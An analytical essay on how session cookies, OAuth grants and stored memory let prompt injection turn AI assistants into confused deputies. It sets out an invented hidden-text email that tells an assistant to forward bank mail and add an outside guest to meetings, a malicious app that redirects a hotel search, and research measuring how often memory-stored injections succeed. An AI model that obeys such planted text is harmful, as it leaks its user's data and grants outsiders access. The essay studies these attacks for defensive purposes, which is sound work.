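# Session lifetime and ambient authority as attack surfaces in AI assistants

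## How an assistant comes to act as its user

Session lifetime and ambient authority are two properties of an AI assistant's access to its user's accounts. Session lifetime is how long a service treats requests as coming from a user who signed in earlier. Ambient authority is authority that applies automatically to every request a program makes, without anyone choosing it for that request. Both are part of the assistant's attack surface, meaning the places where an outsider can try to make it do something its user did not want. A sentence in an email that the assistant will later read may be enough, without the outsider having to steal a password or break into a computer.

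Earlier assistants mostly answered questions and left any action to people. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, wrote that a chatbot helps to draft an email reply, while an agent can in theory receive the email, work out an answer and send it. To do this, the agent needs the mail service to accept its requests as the user's own. The service does so through sessions, cookies and tokens, which engineers designed for people and ordinary programs.

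### Sessions and cookies

Browsers fetch pages over HTTP, a protocol that treats each request separately. When a browser asks a mail service for the inbox and, a second later, for one message in it, nothing in the protocol links the two requests, so the server would have to check again who is asking. It could require the password every time, but *Session Management*, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, advises against this. People who must repeatedly prove who they are find workarounds that defeat the purpose of the check.

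The service starts a session when the user logs in with a password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code from a phone. The server checks them, generates a random string, stores it with the user's account and returns it as a session cookie, a value that the browser saves for that site. From then on, the browser automatically attaches the cookie to its requests to the site. The server uses the string to find the account and answers the request.

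NIST requires a session secret to be at least 64 bits long, which allows about 1.8 × 10^19 values and makes guessing one impractical, but an attacker may still be able to steal one. An ordinary session cookie is a bearer token, meaning it works for whoever holds it, with no further proof. The technology site Notebookcheck points out that such a cookie opens the account without the password or second factor.

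Much of the standard advice on cookies therefore concerns theft. Services should send cookies only over encrypted connections, keep them out of reach of scripts on the page and limit them to as few host names as practical. These measures do not check who is operating the browser, which attaches the same cookie whether a person or a program clicks "Send". A service might notice the difference by watching for unusual behavior during the session, which NIST permits but does not require.

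### What the browser keeps apart

People keep many sites open at once, and some are hostile. Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the combination of a page's scheme, host and port. Two pages from the same host have different origins if one was loaded over HTTPS and the other over HTTP. Under the same-origin policy, a script on a page from one origin cannot read pages or responses from another unless the other site allows it. This prevents a script on an unknown site from reading an inbox open in another tab.

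The same-origin policy mostly restricts what a page can read from other sites. A page can still cause the browser to send requests to them, for instance by loading an image or submitting a form. Depending on how the other site has set its cookies, the browser may attach the user's session cookie to that request. The hostile page can't read the response, but the request may already have changed something. Attackers have used this method, called cross-site request forgery, for decades. Cookies also follow different boundaries from the policy, since a site can share a cookie among its subdomains and browsers ignore the port when deciding whether to send one.

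More important for assistants, the policy restricts scripts inside pages but not the person using the browser, who can read a sentence in one tab and type it into another. An assistant that operates the browser can do the same. It can read the unknown site, then the inbox, and copy text between them in either direction, and the browser will treat this as ordinary use.

### Grants and tokens

Programs can also reach an account without a browser session. The usual method is OAuth, a standard by which a user lets one application use an account at another service without handing over the password. For a calendar it runs as follows:

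1. The application sends the user's browser to the calendar service with a list of the permissions it wants, such as reading events.
2. The user signs in on the calendar service's own page and approves the list. The approval creates a grant, a standing permission for the application to use the account, which lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. The scope of the grant is the part that says which data and actions it covers.
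3. The calendar service sends the browser back to the application with a one-time code. The application's server exchanges the code for an access token, a short-lived credential for calling the service, and in many cases also for a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens.
4. The application attaches the access token to each call. Once the token expires, the application presents the refresh token and receives a new one. The user takes no part in this step and need not be online.

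A grant is a large improvement over a shared password because the user can withdraw it without changing the password, and it can cover much less than the whole account. A session cookie usually lets its holder do everything the user can do on the site, except the few actions for which the site asks for the password again.

A credential is weak evidence that the user is present, because tokens can stay valid long after the user has left. NIST forbids services to treat an access token alone as a sign that the user is present. People often want an assistant to work while they are away, as when they ask for a morning summary to be ready when they wake up.

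### Two routes into an account

A browser agent is an assistant that reads pages, clicks and submits forms in a browser, often one where the user is signed in. Its access depends on which browser it uses. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the company's Chrome extension works in the user's existing profile, with its cookies, open tabs and signed-in sessions, so any site that recognises the user will treat the agent as the user. The desktop app's built-in browser keeps a separate state, so the user has to sign in again.

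A third arrangement moves the browser off the user's device. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that has its own cookies and signed-in sessions and cannot use those in the user's personal browser. This separation helps because the agent can reach only the accounts that the user has signed it into. However, it also puts the session on a machine that the user cannot see, and Notebookcheck notes that the agent keeps working there while the user's laptop is closed.

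Vendors have put much effort into protecting sign-in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a procedure in which a separate model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing. ChatGPT then pauses while the user fills in a form, which passes the password straight to the cloud browser without showing it to the model. Password managers now offer similar protection for Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Vargas (2026), in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without handing over the keys*, reported that 1Password can sign Claude into websites without exposing passwords or one-time codes, but that this protection ends after login. The same limit applies to any scheme of this type, because after login the cookie authenticates the browser's requests whether or not the model ever saw the password.

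Some websites also offer ready-made functions that let an assistant do things like update a shopping cart without clicking through the page. These functions still run on the user's session. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, they use the open page and the signed-in account.

The other route is a connector, which links an assistant to a service through a grant instead of a browser session. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for companies that use ChatGPT, describes how its connectors, which it calls "apps", work with services such as Google Drive, Outlook and GitHub. Usually each user signs in at the outside service and consents to specific scopes, and OpenAI then stores the refresh token, encrypted, on its own platform. When the assistant needs a file, the platform uses the refresh token to obtain a short-lived access token, holds that in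 memory during the call and discards it almost immediately afterwards. For some company-wide connectors, an administrator completes the OAuth step for everybody, and employees never see a consent screen.

The platform never puts a token into the text that the model receives. OpenAI argues that this leaves an attacker little chance of talking the model into revealing one. The argument is sound for theft, but it doesn't address misuse, because an attacker who can get the assistant to make the call doesn't need the token. The platform will supply it. OpenAI has other controls aimed at misuse, including having ChatGPT ask the user for confirmation before it changes anything in an outside system, though according to the whitepaper, administrators can choose how often it must ask.

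### Dots and Muse

The consumer assistants of late 2026 combine the two routes. OpenAI announced its personal agents, called dots, at its developer conference on September 29, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel and budgeting among their tasks. Each dot has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers on December 2. An example in its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* illustrates this access. The dot notices that a television the user bought some weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

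Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that a dot can also sign in to websites through a password manager. The user approves the login once and does not have to approve each later visit. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, explains that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI requires the user to take over to change a password or transfer money, and the dot should ask before making a payment or booking.

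Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8. People write to it in its app or in WhatsApp, and it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for them. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, with its own browser and secure storage for the credentials of every service the user connects. Muse can use those credentials without seeing them. The user decides whether Muse may only read email or also send it. Muse keeps working on longer tasks after the user closes the app, but asks for approval before it sends a message or buys something. A second agent on the same machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

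These accounts come from the companies themselves and describe how their products are meant to work, so they are weaker evidence than an outsider's test would be. They are clear, however, that both products hold working credentials on the vendor's machines and use them while the user is away.

### Prompt injection

An assistant's ability to act as its user would be fairly unremarkable if it took instructions only from that user. Prompt injection is text in material the assistant reads that it follows as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. At the foot of the page, in white text on a white background, the cook has written that assistants should end their summary with a joke about onions. The assistant includes the joke, which is harmless but which the user never requested.

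A web page can direct an assistant because the language model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, and has to judge from wording and context which parts to obey. Vendors train their models to ignore commands in web pages and add filters around them. These measures improve the model's judgment but don't set a fixed boundary between the user's request and the page. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes a page with instructions to open the user's email in a new tab and export the messages to an attacker. The assistant could follow them because the browser is signed in to the user's mail. Srini Devadas of MIT told Nolan that if attackers can trick the assistant, "it is as if you were tricked". Computer scientists have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that uses one party's authority on a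 target that another party picked.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Models have improved greatly since then, but in December 2026 OpenAI was still telling users of dots that its defenses reduce the risk and "do not eliminate it" (quoted by Xcelcor). It seems prudent to assume that some injected instructions will get through and to ask what they can reach when they do.

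### Fourteen days of mail and a calendar

The following example, which recurs below, is invented, and its values are illustrative because real services set their own. On day 0, a user signs an assistant's cloud browser into a mail service, starting a session that will last 14 days. The same afternoon, the user links a calendar through a connector, with a scope that covers reading and changing events. The connector uses access tokens that last one hour each and a refresh token with no fixed expiry. The user then asks for a summary of new mail and the day's appointments every morning at seven. Whether an assistant asks before sending a message depends on the product and its settings, and this user has told it not to ask.

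Every morning at seven, usually while the user is asleep, the vendor's server starts the assistant. The cloud browser opens the mail site and attaches the session cookie. The last calendar access token expired hours ago, so the connector uses the refresh token to get a new one and fetches the day's events. The model reads the mail and the events and writes the summary.

On day 3, a stranger sends the user an email that looks like a delivery notice. White text under the signature instructs any assistant reading the message to forward the latest email from the user's bank to an outside address, and to add that address as a guest to every meeting that week. If the assistant follows these instructions, the browser will send the forwarding request with a cookie that has eleven days left, so the mail service will receive it from a valid session. The connector will send the calendar request with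 an access token that is a few seconds old, and the request will be within the scope that the user approved.

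## Ambient authority and the confused deputy

In the mail-and-calendar example, the stranger who writes the day 3 email never obtains the session cookie or the access token. The stranger only chooses an outside address, and the browser and the connector supply the credentials. Computer scientists described this weakness before the web existed, in programs unrelated to AI, and their analysis applies to assistants with few changes.

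*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The "user" here is whatever makes the request, usually a program. The paper compares this to a world without keys, where a door opens when someone entitled to enter walks up to it. Unix handles files this way. A program asks for a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. Session cookies have the same property, since the person, script or assistant that causes a request never has to decide to use the account holder's authority.

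Every request also needs a designation, which names the object or action the authority will be used on. When authority is ambient, the requester needs to supply only the designation. This is a problem when the designation comes from someone other than the party whose authority will be used.

### Hardy's compiler

The standard illustration dates from 1988. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

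1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers could run it and could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The engineers wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so they made the compiler write to a file named STAT, also in SYSX. For this they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
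3. SYSX also contained BILL, the billing records, which customers had no right to change.
4. A customer learned the name BILL and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system. The operating system found that the compiler had the license and allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Customers were allowed to name an output file, and the compiler's license allowed it to write in SYSX, but nothing checked whether that license was meant to apply to the file a customer designated. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to keep their authorities separate.

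The obvious fixes do not work well. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject BILL as an output file name, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would acquire more. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler state whether it was acting on its own authority or the customer's. This would have protected the billing records, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and not all of these concerned files.

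Hardy also noticed that the code for writing debugging output was correct when first written. It became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler a license for an unrelated purpose.

### Joining the name to the right

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and also carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability to STAT and use it only for statistics. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability to the output file instead of typing its name. Since the customer would have no capability to BILL, they could not direct the compiler to write to it.

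Miller and colleagues call this property "No Designation Without Authority" and argue that access lists cannot provide it. An access list is stored with the file and lists the people who may use it, while a program that wants the file supplies the file's name. The system therefore gets the name and the right to use the file separately and combines them only when it checks access. By then, it can't tell who supplied the name.

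A sharing link with a long random address approximates a capability, because whoever has the link can both name the document and open it. The approximation is imperfect because anyone with the link can copy it into a message. KeyKOS, the capability-based operating system that Hardy's company built, keeps capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program can't give one away by writing it into a text file. This would be useful for a language model, which constantly reads and writes text.

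A program that uses capabilities can still be confused. Miller and colleagues describe someone who has a ring of distinct keys and tries each one until the door opens. The keys are not ambient, but this person is no safer than Hardy's compiler. A program has to keep track of what each capability is for. An assistant with one capability to write to the user's bank and another to write to the user's employer could still use the wrong one if a page confused it.

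The idea has come back with AI agents. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* argues that authorization for agents should specify which actions its holder may take on which resource, instead of leaving services to infer this from the holder's identity or role. Few services issue authorization this specific today. A mail service's session covers the whole mailbox, whichever message a request names.

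### From forged requests to browser agents

Cross-site request forgery follows the same pattern as Hardy's example, with a browser in place of the compiler. A form on the hostile page designates the action, and the browser submits it with the user's session, which authorizes it. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, calls this the web's best-known confused deputy. The usual defenses make the server check that a request came from its own pages.

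An attacker doesn't need to supply a form to exploit a browser agent. The text of a page specifies the message to forward, the button to press or the address to enter, and the session supplies the authority as before. The agent then fills in the real form on the mail service's real page. Hossen finds a closer parallel in clickjacking, in which an attacker disguises a genuine page so that the user's own click lands on a genuine button. In both attacks, an outsider supplies the reason for pressing a real button.

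Hardy's remark about correct code applies here too. When only people operated browsers, the mail service's developers may have been right to accept any properly submitted form from a signed-in browser. This became unsafe when their customers started using agents, even though the developers had changed nothing.

Connectors are a less clear case because the platform has to select a token for each call, whereas a browser attaches cookies automatically. That authority is arguably not ambient as Miller and colleagues define it. But the calendar token in the example covers every event, and the model writes the event and the guest to add as separate text. Someone with no right to a meeting can therefore still designate it. Miller and colleagues rate systems of this type as better than ambient ones at avoiding confused deputies, and systems that join designation to authority as best.

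### Excess permission and theft

People often discuss ambient authority together with two other faults that need different repairs. One is excess permission. The calendar connector is allowed to change events, although the morning summary only needs to read them. Limiting it to reading is worth doing and would stop the stranger from adding a guest. But a user who also wants the assistant to arrange meetings needs the wider scope. The permission then fits the user's needs exactly, and the stranger can still use all of it. Miller and colleagues make the same point about the compiler, which in their simplified version has good reason to write to BILL but uses that access for the wrong purpose. Authority can also be broad without being ambient, as when a program holds ten thousand keys but must pick one for each request.

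Credential theft is another way to misuse a session. A thief with a copied session cookie has much more control than the stranger in the example, who is limited to what the assistant can be persuaded to do. But the stranger needs much less access and doesn't have to steal the cookie. Because the cookie never leaves its own browser, measures that make a stolen cookie useless elsewhere don't stop the stranger's attack.

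### Two definitions of a confused agent

Writers on AI agents do not agree on what makes one a confused deputy. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use the term when an agent has permissions that its user lacks. If R is the set of permissions, and (a, t) ∈ R means that party a may access target t, then an agent that accesses t is a confused deputy when

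(user, t) ∉ R and (agent, t) ∈ R.

In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work. The agent answers the question, so the employee gets the salaries without any prompt injection.

Hossen uses "confused deputy" for an agent that works in its user's session and so has exactly the user's permissions. The problem is that a page's content determines how the agent uses them. Hossen calls the result an authority-boundary failure and defines it narrowly as an action in the user's session that grants lasting access to the user's resources, with details that the user's task does not contain.

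Siu and colleagues' definition suits assistants that many people share, such as company-wide connectors that an administrator consents to on everyone's behalf. One fix that follows from it is to check the user's permissions as well as the agent's. That check would not stop the attack in the mail example, because the user is allowed to forward the bank's email. Siu and colleagues classify that attack as indirect prompt injection, which in their framework requires an instruction from an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's task. A company that tested its assistant only for confused deputies in their sense could judge it safe even though any web page could direct it.

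Hossen's definition covers a page that gets an agent to approve a stranger's access to an account. It excludes the salary request, which matches the employee's task because the task mentions salaries. It also excludes the forwarded bank email, which has the same structure but discloses information once and grants no lasting access.

Hardy's compiler fits both descriptions. The compiler had the right to change BILL and the customer did not. The customer named the file, but the authority came from another party. The formula of Siu and colleagues seems to cover every case if "user" becomes "whoever designated the target". That is the employee for the salaries, the stranger for the bank's email and the customer for BILL, and none of them has a right to the target they named.

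The wider condition is harder to test because it requires establishing who designated the target. A service can look up a user's permissions in a table, but determining which of the texts in a model's context caused it to act is a research problem. Siu and colleagues treat a perfect answer as an idealization that real defenses can only approximate.

### Why a valid session proves too little

The case against relying on the session can be set out in four steps:

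1. A service treats a valid session as evidence that the account holder chose the request.
2. Text written by an outsider can choose requests inside a valid session.
3. Such requests carry the same session, and often take the same form, as requests the account holder chose.
4. So a valid session does not show that the account holder chose the request.

The opening premise describes normal practice for ordinary requests, but many services ask for the password again before a few sensitive actions. Hossen's experiments support the claim about outsiders' text. In all 73 attack runs without a defense, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the action planted in the page.

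When a request reaches the mail service from a signed-in browser, the session is valid whether the user chose the request or a page caused the user's assistant to send it. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is therefore 1, so the session doesn't help the service tell them apart. It is still excellent evidence against a stranger with no access to the browser, who would almost never have a valid session. To decide between the user and a page, the service can rely only on how common page-caused requests are, and it has no good way to find that out.

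### Will better models settle it?

The argument depends on outsiders being able to choose an assistant's requests, and they will lose that ability if models stop obeying injected text. This objection is serious because models have improved quickly. The best figures come from system cards, the reports on capabilities and safety tests that developers publish with new models. The technology site VentureBeat reported the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported those for later Claude models.

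| Model | Test | Attempts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general | 15 | 2.0% |
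| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | not given | 0% |

The tests differ, so the rows do not form a single trend, but the Gray Swan rate fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it covered.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random, and they can try again. The figures for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface show how much repeated attempts can raise the success rate.

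A low success rate still matters when an attack reaches many targets. If an injected email worked once in ten thousand times, a stranger who sent it to a million people with mail-reading assistants would succeed in about a hundred accounts. Ordinary phishing also succeeds rarely but reaches many people, and that isn't treated as a reason to give up email. An assistant that is harder to fool than its user may even make an account safer.

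The mail service, however, cannot identify which assistant is operating the browser. It might be the newest Claude model with every safeguard, or a small model that someone runs at home. The service has to set one rule for all of them, and a vendor's success rate is little help in judging a particular request. The likelihood ratio stays at 1 however good the best model becomes. Better models make page-chosen requests rarer, and if those requests become rare enough, the service can reasonably ignore them for actions that are easy to undo. For a transfer of money or a new forwarding rule, the service would still need something it can check for itself.

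An assistant can also make an unwanted request without an attacker. Siu and colleagues imagine an assistant that a user has asked to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a brand of pan, and the assistant adds a new skillet to the cart. No one told it to, and a model that resisted every injection might still make this mistake.

### Does a task authorize whatever it entails?

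Another reply is that the account holder chose these requests indirectly by handing over the task. A person who asks an assistant to order the ingredients for dinner doesn't expect to approve each one.

This seems right about kinds of action but wrong about some of their details. In one of Hossen's scenarios, a user tells an agent to complete any pending setup tasks listed in a guide to a billing system. An outsider has added a task to the guide, to register a webhook, which is an address where the billing system will send notice of future events. Registering webhooks is the sort of work the user asked for. But authorizing the agent to register an address doesn't mean the user authorized any particular address.

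For most details the difference is harmless, because any sensible choice will do. It matters when a detail decides who receives money, data or access. Siu and colleagues try to draw the line by asking whether an action serves the user's objective, but that is a separate question from who was entitled to choose the action's details. In one of their examples, a recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and the assistant pays with that card. They call this a violation, since only the user should choose the card. Yet their formal condition accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the user's objective, and they stipulate that this payment does, so the condition permits it.

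### Hard cases

The argument from delegation is strongest when the user knowingly hands over the choice of details by saying, "Do what this page says." Siu and colleagues would let the assistant do whatever serves the user's objective, such as following a recipe that says to bake at 350°F. Hossen's policy is stricter for actions that grant access. If the user refers to a page for the details of a task, none of those details are authorized, and the user has to repeat the request with the webhook address written out. The policy rejects legitimate guides as well as hostile ones, and Hossen did not measure how often users would have to restate a task.

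Each rule seems right for its own kind of task. Baking doesn't use an account, so it matters little who chose the temperature, but a webhook sends the account's data to whoever controls the address. A user who says "do what this page says" has chosen the page, but its contents may have changed since the user last looked. A user who writes out the address at least sees what they are choosing, though they may still copy a hostile address without thinking.

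An agent in a browser with no signed-in accounts has no session for a malicious page to exploit. A page can still get it to return a false summary or fill in a public form, but services will not usually treat the result as the user's action. The exceptions are systems that admit anyone on the right network, as an office wiki may, because they give the agent ambient authority without a cookie. The protection also ends if the agent can sign in. Hossen cites work by Guo and colleagues on pages that present a login as a necessary step and lead agents to submit the user's credentials to an attacker.

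An agent that can only read cannot forward the bank's email or add a guest to a meeting. But it still uses the account holder's authority when it opens a message, and a web page can determine which message it opens. The agent can then leak the message's contents, for example by including them in the address of the next page it loads. Siu and colleagues define a separate condition for this, data isolation, which fails when information reaches a destination that its source has no permission to send it to, even if nothing in the account has changed.

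## What outlives a session: logins, grants, conversations and stored instructions

People use the word "session" for the time they are signed in to a website, for a chat with an assistant and for one run of a scheduled task. Ending one of these often leaves the others as they were. Four lifetimes matter once an assistant has read an injected instruction:

- A login lasts until the user signs out, the service ends the session or the cookie expires.
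- A grant lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. Signing out of the calendar's website doesn't affect it, because the connector uses its own tokens.
- A conversation lasts as long as the user keeps adding to the same chat. Everything in it can influence the next answer, including web pages the assistant has read and data that tools have returned.
- Stored state is whatever the assistant keeps for later conversations, such as memory entries, files and scheduled tasks. It lasts until someone deletes or overwrites it, and it usually has no expiry date.

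Suppose the day 3 email in the mail-and-calendar example goes beyond a single forwarding request and gets the assistant to save a rule in its memory to share bank emails and new meetings with the outside address. This is a stored injection, a prompt injection saved in lasting state that takes effect in a later session. On day 5, the user notices something odd and starts to clean up.

| What the user does | Mail login in the cloud browser | Calendar grant | Saved rule |
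|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the chat | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Deletes the stranger's email | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Signs out of the mail site on a laptop | Usually remains | Remains | Remains |
| Signs out in the cloud browser | Ends | Remains | Remains |
| Revokes the calendar grant | Remains | Ends | Remains |
| Deletes the rule from memory | Remains | Remains | Ends |

A worried user would probably start by closing the chat and deleting the email, but neither changes anything in the table. Only the last action in the table removes the rule, and the user has to know that the rule exists. A copy of the text may also remain in the old chat if it is still open.

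Waiting for the login to expire doesn't remove the rule either. On day 14 the mail cookie expires, and the next morning's summary fails. The user signs in again to get the summary, which gives the saved rule access to the mailbox for another 14 days.

### A one-hour token and an instruction without a time limit

Services keep access tokens short-lived so that a stolen one soon stops working. In the example, each calendar token lasts an hour, so a thief who copies one fifty minutes after it was issued can use it for only ten minutes.

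The one-hour limit on tokens does not stop the injected instruction from working, because the assistant refreshes the token itself. Over ninety mornings the connector will use ninety tokens, each still fresh when the calendar service receives it. The limit restricts only what someone can do with a token away from the connector, and the stranger needs only the connector.

Grants can keep working long after the people who approved them have stopped thinking about them. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes the breach of Salesloft Drift, a marketing service whose chat agent connects to customers' Salesforce and Google accounts. Attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, moved from there into Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. Many of the tokens were months old but still worked in August, when the attackers used them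 against more than 700 organizations. The traffic looked normal because the tokens were valid. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells products for managing such credentials, but the dates of the breach support the point regardless of that interest.

Revoking the stolen tokens would have ended the thieves' access in that breach, but a stored injection can survive revocation. If the user in the example revokes the calendar grant and reconnects the calendar a month later, the rule in memory will apply to the new grant as it did to the old one.

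### Conversations that several apps share

A conversation usually ends sooner than a grant, but while it lasts it can carry an instruction from one service to another. ChatGPT lets users connect apps from other companies, and all the apps in a chat share the same context, which is the text the model reads before it answers. A user can look up a flight with one app and then say "add the departure to my calendar", and the model will take the time from the first app's output and pass it to the second. The apps have separate grants and can't call each other, but each can add text that the model will read when it calls the other.

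In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) tested whether a malicious app could exploit this. They built one app that finds tourist attractions and another that searches for hotels, and connected both to their own accounts. The user asks for viewpoints in Tokyo. The attractions app returns a genuine list, but it also posts a message into the chat saying that the user is really going to Osaka. When the user later asks for hotels, the model calls the hotel app with Osaka as the location, and the app, working correctly, returns hotels in the wrong city. In a second version, the message tells the model to call the hotel app immediately, without any request from the user.

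Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models the researchers tested in May 2026, though one model needed different wording. The researchers report only whether each attack succeeded on each model, so their results don't show how often it would fail.

The malicious app posted its message through a function that OpenAI provides for ordinary tasks, such as asking the model to summarize an app's results. Of the 888 apps listed in May 2026, 75 used this function. It also accepted two undocumented settings. One gave the message the priority of a system instruction, which models are trained to rank above the user's words, and the other hid the message from the user. The attack worked without either setting, and the researchers found no published app that used them. They told OpenAI, but the settings still worked when they wrote the paper.

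The model is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It may call every connected app, while the attractions app may call only its own tools. By choosing the city, the attractions app directs the model's use of permissions that the app itself lacks. Keeping the two apps' grants separate doesn't prevent this, because the model can use both.

Starting a new chat would end the contamination, but disconnecting the malicious app halfway through probably would not, since its message is already in the text the model reads. But if the model saves the false destination to memory as a fact about the user, it will remain after the conversation ends. Wang, Jha and Lin mention this possibility but did not test it.

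### Testing what happens in the next session

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did test it with a different agent. The paper compares stored injection to stored cross-site scripting, an older attack in which someone saves a script on a website, perhaps in a comment, and the script runs in the browser of anyone who later opens the page. In both attacks, the harm can occur long after the attacker has left.

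Their test agent had a memory, a workspace for files and 14 tools, including email. It worked in simulated shopping, travel and finance services. They wrote 486 cases, which differed in where the agent would store the text and in what the text was meant to change. Each case ran as follows:

1. The agent starts in a fresh copy of the environment, receives the adversarial request and may save something as a result.
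2. The researchers end the session and discard the conversation. They keep only the stored state.
3. A new session begins with an ordinary request that contains nothing adversarial.
4. The researchers check what the agent saved, whether the new session loaded it into the model's context, and whether the agent then did what the attacker wanted.

Let N be the number of attempts, N_W the number in which the agent saved the text, N_I the number of those in which the later session loaded it, and N_A the number of those in which the agent acted on it. The end-to-end success rate is then

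N_A / N = (N_W / N) × (N_I / N_W) × (N_A / N_I).

Xie and colleagues ran every case three times on five models. On average, the agent saved the text in 77.4% of attempts, the later session loaded 86.3% of what the agent had saved, and the agent acted on 64.6% of what it loaded. End to end, 41.9% of the attacks succeeded. Multiplying the three averages gives a slightly different figure, 43.2%, because each stage was averaged separately. The next table averages each model's results over the three services.

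| Model | Saved | Loaded later | Acted on | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.9% | 98.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 88.7% | 78.7% | 47.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 47.9% | 96.4% | 88.8% | 40.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 82.7% | 77.6% | 62.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.2% | 71.6% | 25.2% | 16.9% |

GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 have almost the same total for different reasons. GLM-5.1 often declined to save the text but nearly always acted on it once saved, while MiniMax-M2.7 saved most of it but more attempts failed at each later step. Llama-3.1-8B did best, although it is a small model from 2024. It saved nine requests in ten and then mostly failed to act on them, which may reflect limited ability more than caution.

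When the agent did not save the text, it had usually refused outright (71.3% of those failures). When saved text did not load in the later session, it was mostly because the agent had not searched its memory (79.4%). These loading failures protect the user only by luck, since a slightly different request might have prompted a search.

### Facts, actions and preferences

Attacks that used saved text to plant a false fact succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for those meant to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for those meant to change its preferences.

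Xie and colleagues explain the gap by how much the text has to overcome. For a false fact to work, the model only has to accept it, and an assistant has little reason to doubt its own notes. To change an action, the text must alter which tools the model calls or what it passes to them. A new preference must displace the criteria the agent already uses to choose. The failures fit this explanation: among attacks that reached the model's context and still failed, 52.7% failed because the agent kept to its existing criteria.

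The lower rate for actions is only partly reassuring, because a false fact can lead to a harmful action. Suppose the assistant has saved a wrong email address for the user's accountant. If the user then asks it to send the accountant a tax form, the form will go to a stranger. Training the model to ignore instructions from outsiders would not prevent this, because the only instruction it follows here is the user's.

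How often the stored text reached the model also depended on where the agent saved it. Some storage, such as a user profile, is loaded into the model's context at the start of every session, so text saved there reached the model in 100% of later sessions. Text in storage that the agent has to search reached it only about half the time.

Filters did little to help. Xie and colleagues tested four publicly available filters for injections or other unsafe content. These detected between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks in the first session, and between 0.4% and 36.2% in the second, when the saved text reappeared. Detecting such attacks by examining one passage at a time is difficult because a note about a changed address looks like any other note. The study did not cover the filters that companies selling assistants use themselves.

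### Can a stranger get something saved?

The 77.4% in the first step probably overstates a stranger's chances. The test agent received the adversarial request directly, whereas the stranger in the example can only send an email that the assistant will read while doing something else.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both agents load a file of standing instructions when they start, and both can edit it. The researchers tried to use outside content to make the agents rewrite such files. This rarely worked in their early attempts, so they did not measure a success rate and instead put the malicious text into the files themselves. They point out that users may also add malicious text by accident when they copy instruction files shared online without reading every line.

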